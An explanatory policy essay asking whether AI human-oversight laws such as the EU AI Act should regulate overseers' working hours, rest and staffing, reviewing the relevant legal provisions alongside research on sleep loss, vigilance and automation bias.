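# Whether AI human-oversight laws should include fatigue and staffing requirements

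## What human oversight asks of people, and what fatigue is

Human oversight means monitoring an artificial intelligence (AI) system or reviewing its outputs, with the power to override or stop it. Governments in many countries now treat it as a safeguard. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes Ben Green's analysis of 41 policy documents from around the world, which found repeated calls to limit fully automated decisions and to leave room for human discretion. The European Union's AI Act requires that competent people oversee the systems it classes as high-risk and have a way to intervene, such as a stop button.

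Suppose a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, has met the Act's requirements. It has trained an overseer, given her the authority to intervene and put the stop button on her desk. She is also in the eleventh hour of her sixth consecutive night shift. The Act does not regulate her hours, her rest or the number of colleagues who share the work. Regulators of aviation, nuclear power, pipelines and shipping do control these things for comparable jobs. Should a law on AI oversight do the same, and if so, how should legislators write the rule? That depends first on what the overseer does during her shift.

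### The work

Some overseers monitor a running system continuously. For example, one person in a control room might watch a fleet of automated vehicles and have no reason to act for most of the shift.

Other overseers review individual outputs. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

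The remaining kind of work is answering a system's requests for help. For example, an automated vehicle may drive itself but need a person's confirmation before changing lanes. The person waits for a request, then has to understand a situation they were not following a moment ago and decide.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort such jobs by what happens when the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the process produces no result until they act, and a switch if the system carries on by default but they can step in to change or stop the outcome. The fleet watcher is a switch, and the person who confirms lane changes is a gate. An output reviewer can be either, depending on whether a grade needs a signature to take effect or stands until somebody objects.

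This distinction matters when people are tired. If the person at the switch dozes, the system's error goes through, and there may be no trace that anyone failed. At a gate, doing nothing causes a delay that somebody will probably notice, so a tired person is more likely to fail by approving too quickly. Baum and Laux reserve the legal term "human oversight" for the switch and count a mandatory sign-off as part of the decision itself. But they also point out that the same person can hold both roles. A roster covers that person's whole shift, so a rule on hours has to account for both. Even a well-rested person can't make some interventions. In their example, emergency braking happens too fast for a human to correct in the moment.

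### Fatigue and its sources

Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform caused by sleep loss, long waking hours, time of day or sustained work. Aviation uses a similar definition. *Cabin Crew Fatigue Management*, guidance from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), gives the causes as sleep loss or extended wakefulness, circadian phase (the point in the body's daily cycle) and mental or physical workload.

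According to ICAO's *FM Approaches*, the drive for sleep increases with time awake, and even one night of shorter or poorer sleep lowers a person's ability to function the next day. The body clock produces daily highs and lows in performance. It also affects when and how well people can sleep, so night workers have trouble both on shift and when they try to sleep the following morning. Time on task adds to fatigue, since hours of unbroken concentration tire even someone who arrived rested.

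In the US nuclear regulations, *§ 26.5 Definitions* (eCFR) defines acute fatigue as fatigue from causes within the past 24 hours, and cumulative fatigue as the increase in fatigue over consecutive sleep-wake periods that results from inadequate rest. A cap on shift length would help with the acute fatigue of the overseer's eleventh hour, but not with the cumulative fatigue of her sixth night.

A drafter will have to decide whether to count workload as a cause of fatigue, because the nuclear and aviation industries disagree. The nuclear rule's general definition attributes fatigue to inadequate rest alone, although its definition of acute fatigue mentions task demands. ICAO includes workload among the causes, so under its approach an employer must look at what people do on duty as well as give them enough time off, which would be sufficient under the narrower definition.

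### What sleep does not cure

Adequate sleep, time off and a schedule that fits the body clock relieve most fatigue. But well-rested overseers can still miss errors for other reasons, so a rule that addresses only fatigue will achieve less than its drafters expect.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals as monitoring continues. Even a well-rested person can show it, and will show it again on the next watch. Breaks help by interrupting the task, so the remedy is either shorter periods at the screen, with a colleague to take over, or a job that gives the person more to do. Faas and colleagues favor the second approach. They warn that long monitoring can make the role monotonous, stressful or remote from the expert's own skills, and they want interfaces that keep the expert engaged. In practice, the decrement is hard to distinguish from fatigue. Both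 grow with time on task, and ICAO notes that low workload may unmask sleepiness, so a drowsy person who would have coped with a busy shift may fall asleep on a quiet one. If someone monitoring at night misses an alarm, an investigator may never learn which of the two was the cause.

Overload is the opposite problem, in which a person has more work than they can do properly in the time available. The graders who had 15 seconds per answer were at least close to it. Overload calls for fewer cases per person, more people, or a slower system, because sleep does not give overseers more time. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting overseers reduce the speed at which the system produces outputs, or using a tool to pick out the cases that need human review. Fatigue does, however, reduce the workload a person can handle. ICAO observes that high workload may exceed the capacity of a fatigued individual,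 so a caseload the overseer manages at ten in the morning could be too much at four.

Despite its name, approval fatigue is mainly a habit. People have accepted so many similar prompts that they accept the next one without reading it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes users who "click approve reflexively". Approval fatigue differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking, because it comes from repeated requests and can affect people who do not trust the system at all. Most of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands for a developer and may need permission hundreds of times in a session. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links the habit to what psychologists call decision fatigue, and finds that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to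 allow everything. A prompt to run a script with an ordinary name looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts concern harmless commands, so the rate alone proves little. Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions, with one prompt partway through each session showing a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

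These numbers need some care because Anthropic was making the case for its own automated reviewer, and the testers had no project at risk. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking the same people over time. The experiment also cannot separate habit from boredom or tiredness. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of single permission requests. This difference fits habit and prompt design somewhat better than tiredness, since tired users would presumably be tired for both, although a plan may simply contain more to object to. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115. It concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, and that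 a tool should therefore not treat a long run of approvals as a statement of what the user wants.

The remedies are design changes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two. A developer can confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and let it act there without asking. Anthropic reports that this cut prompts by 84%. Alternatively, the user can approve a whole plan instead of each step. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* proposes fixed rules that block dangerous actions and allow low-risk ones, leaving only the rest to a person.

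All of these reduce the number of human decisions, so protection depends on whether somebody configured the sandbox or classified the risks correctly. Setting the rules in advance can also go wrong. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and the policies they wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than action-by-action approval did. Whatever the best design is, the provider (the company that develops the system and puts it on the market) controls much of it, and limiting the deployer's shift lengths would not change that part.

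### When oversight is effective

Sterz and colleagues, who come from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, offer a way to see where hours and staffing fit among everything else that an overseer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be the reduction of risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power. She can make a relevant change to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives her only a pseudo-option.
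- Epistemic access, or access to information. She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- Self-control. She can decide on any course of action open to her and follow through.
- Fitting intentions. She wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest or lack of motivation gets in the way.

Effectiveness is a matter of degree in this account, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

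Fatigue most clearly affects self-control. Sterz and colleagues give severe sleep deprivation as one way to lose it, and a second example is the fleet watcher from earlier, whose job is so dull that even a well-rested person's mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues also list exhaustion as a threat to access to information and to fitting intentions. Exhaustion doesn't affect causal power, because the button works just as well at the end of the night as at the beginning.

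Sterz and colleagues do not list understaffing by name, but they do list time pressure, which a shortage of people can create. Time pressure threatens access to information, because an overseer with only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not understand it. In extreme cases it removes causal power, because the chance to override passes before she can reach the control. Understaffing can also exhaust her if nobody can relieve her. Between them, too few people and too little rest can undermine all four conditions, which is a reason to consider working hours and staffing levels together. This mapping is conceptual, and they say that parts of it still need considerable empirical research.

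Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, access to information and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. On this account, if the overseer on her sixth night is so short of sleep that she has lost self-control, she is not morally responsible for the error she lets through. The deployer that wrote the roster may well be, since it had the power to change the schedule and could have known the risk. They caution that their idea of responsibility is not a blueprint for legal liability, but it suggests that a law that designates a responsible human but doesn't cover her working conditions might put the burden on the wrong party.

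In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that regulators often put a person into an algorithmic decision carelessly, setting up both the person and the larger system to fail. They want the law to regulate the human and the machine as one system, and they cite railroads and nuclear reactors as fields where it has done so with some success.

Older safety industries offer three tools for regulating fatigue and staffing. Prescriptive limits set fixed legal maximums for hours and minimums for rest. Fatigue risk management requires the organisation to identify, measure and reduce its own fatigue risk and to show that its controls work. A formal system for doing this is called a fatigue risk management system (FRMS). Staffing requirements set how many qualified people must be on duty, or how much work an employer may give each of them, and they act most directly on overload.

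## Reading what the law already says about hours, rest and staffing

The AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that these make up 5–15% of the AI systems on the EU market. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. Annex I covers AI used as a safety component in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices.

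No deployer has to comply with the high-risk rules yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the original deadlines of August 2026 and August 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that the Act's core requirements are unchanged. Legislators who want to regulate overseers' hours therefore have more than a year to do so before any deployer must organise its oversight under the Act.

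### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 governs how a provider designs and documents its system. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, override or ignore it, and stop the system safely.

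Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. Article 14 covers two of them, causal power and access to information, in some detail, but does little for self-control, the condition that fatigue most clearly affects. A lawyer could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system that requires watching a screen for twelve hours without a break. The provider might then have to redesign the system, but Article 14 doesn't directly regulate the deployer's roster.

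The article sets a minimum number of people only in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the settings where a false match could do the most harm.

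The two-person rule applies to each decision, but it does not limit how many matches the pair check in a shift or how long they have been awake. As a hypothetical example, if each reviewer wrongly confirmed one false match in ten, and their errors were unrelated, both would confirm one in a hundred. At the end of a night shift, each might wrongly confirm three in ten, and both would then confirm nine in a hundred. Even more would get through if both reviewers misjudged the same blurred images.

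Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Support is the only item that could plausibly cover a colleague to take over, a break or a smaller caseload, but the Act does not define it. Recital 91, which explains the deployer's duties, mentions competence, AI literacy, training and authority, but not support.

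Laux and Ruschemeier argue that lawyers should read Article 26(2) together with Article 14 to work out what support is necessary. Since Article 14 requires effective oversight, a regulator could say that an overseer who cannot leave her screen all night lacks the support she needs. This reading seems reasonable, but a deployer could not tell from it whether eight or ten hours at the screen would be acceptable, and could fairly complain if fined for guessing wrong.

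Article 26(3) makes the regulator's case harder by providing that the duties above do not affect "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it implements the provider's oversight measures. Staff are a resource, and a roster organises their activities. The same paragraph preserves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law, so labour law still applies.

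### Could the instructions for use set the limits?

Binding limits may be possible without amending the law. Article 14(3)(b) allows the provider to identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. The instructions for use must include these measures under Article 13(3)(d), according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. Article 26(1) requires the deployer to take "technical and organisational measures" to ensure it follows the instructions.

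Suppose the provider of a system that helps run a city's water supply tests the alarm screen and finds that operators begin to miss alarms after an hour. The provider could then require, in the system's instructions, that a second operator take over every hour. Article 14 does not exclude this measure, and a deployer that left one person at the screen all night would be violating the instructions.

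The deployer's best reply would be Article 26(3), which leaves it free to organise its own resources. The text better supports reading this as a freedom to choose how to carry out the provider's measures than as a freedom to refuse any instruction about staff, because the freedom exists "for the purpose of implementing" those measures. On that reading, the deployer would have to follow the hourly handover but could still decide whom to roster and on what contracts. It could more easily challenge an instruction to employ a particular number of people. Courts are unlikely to settle the point soon, given the application dates.

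A bigger weakness is that providers have little reason to write such instructions. Article 14(3) lets them choose built-in measures, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both, so a provider might rely entirely on a good interface. A limit on session length makes its product more expensive to run than a competitor's. The provider may not know whether a customer's operators work eight-hour or twelve-hour shifts, or how many other screens they watch. An organisation that develops a system for its own use is both provider and deployer, so it would write its own limit.

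Laux and Ruschemeier find a similar mismatch in how the Act treats automation bias. They list tiredness among the causes of the bias, along with workload, task complexity, training, accountability and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload and the working environment. Yet Article 14(4)(b) makes only the provider responsible for enabling awareness of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier trace this to European product-safety law, which focuses on whoever supplies the product. The legislative process included discussions about giving deployers more responsibility for oversight, but the final wording of Article 14 does not reflect them.

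They think it plausible that Article 26(2) gives deployers a matching duty for the causes deployers control. But a duty of awareness would be a weak way to regulate hours. As they point out, redistributing work can make automation bias less likely without making anyone more aware of it. The reverse problem is worse for a tired overseer, because a notice on her screen could make her fully aware of the bias and leave her just as tired.

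A regulator would also struggle to prove a breach. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one wrong decision rarely demonstrates bias, because psychologists usually need many data points to establish it. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, for instance by checking the time stamps on decisions for signs of poor attention. Article 26(6) of the Act helps a little by requiring deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Those logs may show that an overseer approved forty cases in ten minutes, but usually not that she had worked the previous five nights, and the Act does not require the deployer to keep her roster with them.

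### Standards and official guidance

A technical standard could add some of the missing detail. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to current research on human-AI interaction, perhaps through a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. In 2025 they preferred this to changing the Act because they thought an amendment was unlikely soon. Legislators amended the Act a year later but did not change the wording of Article 14.

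The relevant draft is prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, listed it as still under development in December 2025. Even if the finished standard specified session lengths, those limits would reach deployers only if the provider put them into its instructions. The presumption of conformity covers the requirements for the system itself, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

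The European Commission has not yet explained what "support" includes either. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) deal only with whether a system is high-risk. It plans further guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers, which would be a natural place for that explanation.

AESIA has published a detailed, non-binding guide to Article 14. It recommends a governance structure, training that ends with an assessment, and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs during testing to check whether reviewers notice. A deployer could run the same test at the end of a night shift to measure the effect of fatigue. But the guide sets no session lengths or breaks, and its only staffing number is the two-person check from the Act.

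The guide could make overload worse in one respect. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate each of the system's actions, even if there are many. In one of its examples, a doctor validates or adjusts every dose that an AI-controlled insulin pump proposes. The safety argument is clear, but the guide does not address how many patients one doctor could check properly, so a hospital could follow its advice with far too few doctors.

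Article 27 of the Act also requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it, and to describe in the assessment how they will implement human oversight. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire for these assessments. The questionnaire could easily include a question about the number of reviewers, their caseload and their shifts. Deployers would then have to write down a staffing plan, although this would be much weaker than a limit on caseloads or shifts.

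The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, has made the most direct official statement on working conditions. Its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends stable contracts, fair wages and healthy working hours, and treats decent working conditions as the basis for effective oversight. Its example is social media moderation, where subcontractors' staff may have only seconds to judge each item that an automated system flags, often without any mental health support.

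The EDPS also wants organisations to give reviewers appropriate and sufficient time, and explains why a single fixed time would not suit every task. A reviewer can quickly confirm that a photograph shows a person driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows a driving offence. Since organisations usually automate decisions to make them faster, they are constantly tempted to hurry the reviewer.

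Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used an automated system to compare welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generate debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without proper review because internal targets rewarded volume over accuracy. Shorter shifts would not have solved that problem if the targets had stayed the same.

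However, the EDPS states that the paper does not aim to offer any legal interpretation, so the paper alone cannot establish that a deployer with an exhausting roster has broken the law. Its advice on working hours also gives no figure. It is best taken as evidence that an EU authority considers working conditions part of effective oversight, which a legislator could cite when drafting a rule.

### Staffing and review time in other laws

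EU lawmakers have already adopted a general staffing duty for the automated systems used by digital labour platforms, such as companies that assign deliveries or taxi rides through an app. Article 10 of the 2024 Platform Work Directive requires member states to make these platforms ensure "sufficient human resources" to oversee the systems and evaluate the effects of individual decisions. These staff must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the power to override a decision. They also receive protection against dismissal or other adverse treatment for doing their job.

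This goes further than the AI Act. A platform with one reviewer for a hundred thousand couriers would struggle to claim that its resources were sufficient, whereas under the AI Act it could point to its freedom to organise its own resources. But the directive sets no ratio, caseload or minimum time per decision, and Article 10 does not regulate reviewers' hours or rest. Under Article 11, a platform must reply within two weeks when a worker asks it to review certain decisions. That deadline protects the worker, but it also pressures reviewers at an understaffed platform to hurry.

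The directive does not bind platforms directly, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. There is therefore little practical evidence yet of whether regulators can enforce the "sufficient" standard. The directive does show that EU lawmakers were willing to put a staffing requirement, though a vague one, into an oversight law.

Data protection law creates an indirect reason to give reviewers time. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lending decision depends decisively on it, even when a person formally decides whether to grant the loan. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14(4)(b) and 26(2) of the AI Act and still be making automated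 decisions under the GDPR.

A deployer therefore takes a legal risk if its reviewers are too rushed or tired to depart from the system's output. In practice the risk may be small. Laux and Ruschemeier say that outsiders can almost never prove that a human really made a decision, and proving that a human didn't is presumably about as hard.

American states have approached the subject through rights to human review. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which the legislature reworked in 2026, included a right to appeal adverse decisions on matters such as jobs or loans, with human review if technically feasible. The 2024 text did not specify the reviewer's caseload or how long a review should take.

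The regulations on automated decision-making that California's privacy agency adopted in 2025 are more specific about what a reviewer does. A human counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the system's output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Analysing the output implies some minimum amount of time. The graders in the experiment by Faas and colleagues had less than 15 seconds per answer, and would have had trouble meeting this requirement for a long one. But the regulations don't specify the minimum, so a regulator would have to infer it case by case. They also give businesses a reason to exaggerate their reviewers' role, because a system falls outside the rules if humans are sufficiently involved.

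### Whether general labour law is enough

Deployers may object that a special rule for AI overseers would only duplicate labour law, which already limits working hours. This objection has some merit in the EU, where the Working Time Directive of 2003 sets minimum standards that member states apply through national law and can make stricter.

Suppose the overseer from the opening example works six 12-hour night shifts in a row, with 12 hours off between them, and gets the seventh night off. The table applies the directive's main limits to her schedule.

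| Subject | Limit in the directive | Her roster |
|---|---|---|
| Daily rest | 11 consecutive hours in each 24 | Complies, with 12 hours off |
| Weekly rest | 24 uninterrupted hours in each seven days, plus the 11 hours of daily rest | Complies, with 36 hours off |
| Weekly hours | Average of 48, normally over up to four months | 72 hours this week, lawful if other weeks are short enough |
| Breaks | A break if the working day exceeds six hours; national law or agreements set its length | Complies if she gets that break |
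| Ordinary night work | Average of eight hours in each 24, over a period set nationally or by agreement | Can comply if later shifts bring the average down |
| Night work with special hazards or heavy physical or mental strain | Eight hours in any 24 | Breaks the limit after eight hours |

Her roster may therefore be lawful unless her work falls into the category in the last row. The directive leaves the definition of heavy mental strain to national law and practice or to collective agreements. A member state could decide that continuous monitoring of a high-risk AI system qualifies, and her employer would then have to release her after eight hours. This is probably the simplest way to limit overseers' night shifts in the EU, since it requires no change to the AI Act. However, it would cover only people who regularly work at night and would not help someone who loses concentration during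 a day shift.

The directive also permits many exceptions. A member state may let individual employees opt out of the 48-hour average. Employees who opt out are still entitled to 11 hours of rest a day, but that allows 13 hours of work a day, or 78 hours over six days. Member states can also relax the rules on daily rest, breaks, weekly rest and night work for security and surveillance that requires a permanent presence, and for services that must run continuously. Much control-room oversight could fit either description. Employers must then normally provide equivalent rest at another time, which reduces cumulative fatigue but does little for someone still on shift.

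A further exception applies to managing executives and other people with "autonomous decision-taking powers". It depends on whether a person's working time is unmeasured or whether they determine it themselves, and neither is true of an overseer on a fixed roster. An employer would therefore have a weak argument for applying it to overseers because they can override the system.

The display screen equipment directive of 1990 requires employers to plan the day so that breaks or changes of activity periodically interrupt work at the screen. This comes closer to remedying the vigilance decrement than anything in the Working Time Directive. But the 1990 directive does not say how often the interruptions should come or how long they should last. It also excludes control cabs for vehicles and machinery, so an employer might dispute whether it covers a remote-driving station. EU aviation security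 law is more specific, limiting how long a screener may view X-ray images without a break.

These directives protect the worker's own health and safety, which overlaps only partly with the safety of the people whom an AI system affects. A reviewer might work seven comfortable hours, take every break and go home well rested, having had ten seconds for each asylum file. The applicants would not get the careful review that the AI Act was supposed to give them, even though the reviewer had lost nothing that a limit on hours protects. The Working Time Directive controls neither the number of files per reviewer nor the number of reviewers on duty.

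Labour law also does not cover some overseers. The Working Time Directive protects workers, which generally excludes genuinely self-employed contractors who review outputs for a fee. A court may decide that a contractor who depends on one client and takes its instructions is really a worker, but she would first have to bring a case. A duty in the AI Act could apply to the oversight task, whatever contract the overseer has.

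Another gap arises when overseers work in a different country from the deployer. A bank in Frankfurt might use a credit-scoring system and hire a company on another continent to check the system's decisions overnight. This may reduce fatigue, since the reviewers can work during their own daytime. Under the AI Act, the bank is still a deployer and must assign competent overseers. But the reviewers' hours would normally depend on the labour law of the country where they work, and the bank may never see their rosters.

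In the United States, the labour-law objection is much weaker. The Fair Labor Standards Act requires overtime pay for covered employees after 40 hours in a week, but it sets no maximum hours for adults, and many salaried professionals are exempt from overtime. Under the federal Act alone, an employer could add a seventh twelve-hour night to the overseer's six and owe her at most overtime pay. Some states and industries have stricter rules.

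## Testing whether fatigue weakens oversight enough to justify a rule

Employers currently decide most overseers' hours, breaks and caseloads. Legislators who want to change that need evidence that tired overseers miss errors they would otherwise catch, and miss enough of them to justify the cost of extra staff. Most fatigue research measures other outcomes, such as reaction times or factory injuries, and there is less evidence on tasks that more closely resemble AI oversight.

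### Sleep loss in the laboratory

Hans Van Dongen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on repeated short nights. Science News' *Sleep debt exacts deceptive cost* reports that they studied 48 volunteers aged 21 to 38. Some spent eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, and others went three days without sleep. In the six-hour and four-hour groups, performance declined on every test and worsened over the two weeks.

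The volunteers were largely unaware of this decline. They felt sleepier at first, but their sleepiness ratings then rose only slightly while their performance kept getting worse. The four-hour group did not rate itself significantly sleepier than the six-hour group. An overseer on her sixth night might therefore tell her supervisor that she feels fine when she is too impaired to do the job well. A law that relied on overseers to stop when they felt unfit would not help many of the people it was meant to help.

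soon.works' *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?* points out that the six-hour group in the experiment reached the level of one sleepless night. Only the four-hour group got as bad as people who had gone two nights without sleep, though people sometimes cite the experiment as showing this for six-hour nights. A model that Van Dongen's team fitted to the results gives a similar answer. In it, lapses of attention increase almost in proportion to the time a person spends awake beyond about 15.8 hours a day. Six hours in bed leaves 18 hours awake, an excess of 2.2 hours a day and about 30 hours over two weeks. Someone who skips one night's sleep and stays up until the next evening is awake for 40 hours, an excess of about 24.

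If the overseer sleeps six hours a day between night shifts, after six days she would have built up about 13 hours of excess wakefulness, a little over half of what one sleepless night adds. She is probably worse off than that, because the volunteers slept at night and she works when her body clock favours sleep.

One night off may not be enough to recover from lost sleep. In *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction*, Banks and colleagues limited people to four hours in bed for five nights, then gave them one recovery night of up to ten hours. Longer recovery nights improved people's ability to stay awake and their mental speed, but vigilant attention did not follow the same pattern. An overseer who watches a screen for rare alarms depends more on vigilant attention than on mental speed.

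Sleep loss also affects some people more than others. Van Dongen (2004) discusses an experiment in which Leproult and colleagues deprived eight people of sleep twice. Those whose self-rated vigour fell most the first time also tended to have the largest drop the second time, with a correlation of at least 0.9. A single legal limit will therefore be stricter than some overseers need and too loose for others.

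Comparisons with alcohol express these effects on a scale that legislators already use. *Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997) concluded that moderate fatigue impairs people more than the legally prohibited level of alcohol does. A later project for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau tested 39 transport and army employees both during 28 hours without sleep and after measured doses of alcohol. The tests included visual search, logical reasoning and a vigilance task. According to Scientific American's *Long Working Daze*, people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours did worse on certain tasks than they did with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%, the drink-driving limit in many countries.

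Night workers can easily be awake that long. An overseer who gets up at 1 pm and starts a twelve-hour shift at 7 pm has been awake for 17 hours after eleven hours at work. A reviewer who gets up at 7 am and goes home at 5 pm has been awake for only ten. In *Neurobehavioral functions and sleep architecture during polyphasic and monophasic short sleep schedules*, well-rested participants' performance stayed largely stable for 16 hours after waking. Another group, tested early in the morning after 21 hours awake, became less vigilant and slower. These experiments give legislators good reason to worry about lost sleep and night work, but much less to worry about a long day after a good night's sleep.

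The tests are also simpler than most oversight work. An experiment at Washington State University came closer to real judgement by testing whether people could adapt when circumstances changed. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* reports that sleep loss made this harder. An overseer needs to adapt when a system that has been reliable for months starts making mistakes after an update. However, *Sleep loss hinders decision making in high risk situations* reports that the 13 people in the sleep-deprived group went 62 hours without sleep. No normal roster keeps anyone awake that long, so the experiment identifies a possible weakness but doesn't show how common it would be on a night shift.

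### Accidents at work

Simon Folkard, Philip Tucker and colleagues studied injury records from industrial shift workers. They estimate that accident risk is about a third higher on the fourth night in a row than on the first, and that risk in the twelfth hour of a shift is roughly double the average for the first eight hours. In a factory where workers took a break every two hours, injuries were about twice as common in the last half-hour before a break as in the first half-hour after one.

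These were experienced workers with a strong reason to be careful, unlike students in a laboratory. But injury records wouldn't capture a reviewer's mistakes, because overlooking an error in a file doesn't injure the reviewer. People on long shifts may also do different work from people on short ones, so fatigue may not explain the whole difference.

For AI oversight, the break figures are probably the most useful. Risk rose and fell within two hours, which is too fast for changes in sleep to explain. Time on task is a more likely cause, so a rule that covered only shift lengths and days off would not address this part of the problem.

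### Tired people supervising automation

Experiments in simulated control rooms come closer to AI oversight. In one, Manzey and colleagues trained 32 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and the students could check the diagnosis against the system's readings before accepting it. For half of the students, the aid also carried out the repair once they confirmed it.

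Each student worked one session during the day and one between 4 and 8 am, after more than 20 hours awake. Late in the second session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Sleep loss made students less prone to automation bias. Seven of the 16 who encountered the error during the day accepted it, compared with one of the 16 who encountered it at night. At night, students also spent longer checking each diagnosis (22.7 seconds vs. 19.6) and looked at more of the relevant readings (97% vs. 92%).

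Manzey and colleagues favour the explanation that tired people protect their performance on whatever they see as their main task by working harder at it, and let other things slip. The rest of their results mostly fit this. At night, the students found the work more demanding and responded more slowly to a secondary task. Those who had used the more automated aid also had more trouble diagnosing faults without it at night than during the day. An overseer who must take over from a failing system would be in a similar position.

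The experiment does not show that tired overseers are safer. The difference in accepted errors amounts to six people. The experimenters had explicitly warned the students to check the aid, and each session lasted less than four hours. An employee on her sixth night in a row may be unable to make the special effort that a student can make for one paid night.

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues used the same simulator to test 49 people at either 5 am or 5 pm, without deliberately depriving them of sleep. The 5 am group again monitored the system more often, and did more checks when the automation first gave wrong advice. But the extra checks did not clearly help them diagnose that fault. Accuracy averaged only 17%, with no significant difference between the two groups.

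In a second experiment, 47 people handled four tasks at once, including watching for a red light. They noticed 85% of the red lights at 5 pm but only 64% at 5 am. The gap appeared only when another task, tracking a target, was difficult. Clegg and colleagues note that people had rated the monitoring task as boring and unimportant. In the life-support simulation, by contrast, a conspicuous alarm signaled each fault, and people responded equally fast at both times of day.

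These experiments suggest that fatigue weakens checks most when people treat them as a side duty. Someone whose whole job is to verify an AI system's diagnoses might cope well for a night, but a nurse who has to monitor an AI triage score while caring for patients is more like the participants who missed the red light.

Clegg and colleagues also cite their group's earlier meta-analysis of many experiments, which found that sleep loss harmed simple monitoring and reaction tasks considerably more than complex ones. The harm was about three times as large during the body clock's night as during its day. Someone with the same sleep debt could therefore monitor a system reasonably safely at 3 pm but much less safely at 3 am.

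### Studies of people overseeing AI

Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies. Most of the authors work for the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the workers who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity.

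According to The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*, workers with high oversight demands reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, and those with "brain fry" reported 39% more major errors. *AI Brain Fry*, by theworkforward, describes major errors as mistakes that affect safety or change an outcome.

The survey is good evidence that some workers find overseeing AI exhausting, but it cannot establish that the oversight caused the exhaustion or that the exhaustion caused the errors. People who supervise several AI agents may simply have harder jobs. The question also asked about a symptom and its supposed cause together, so workers who had felt worn out after a day of using AI tools could answer yes only by accepting the researchers' explanation.

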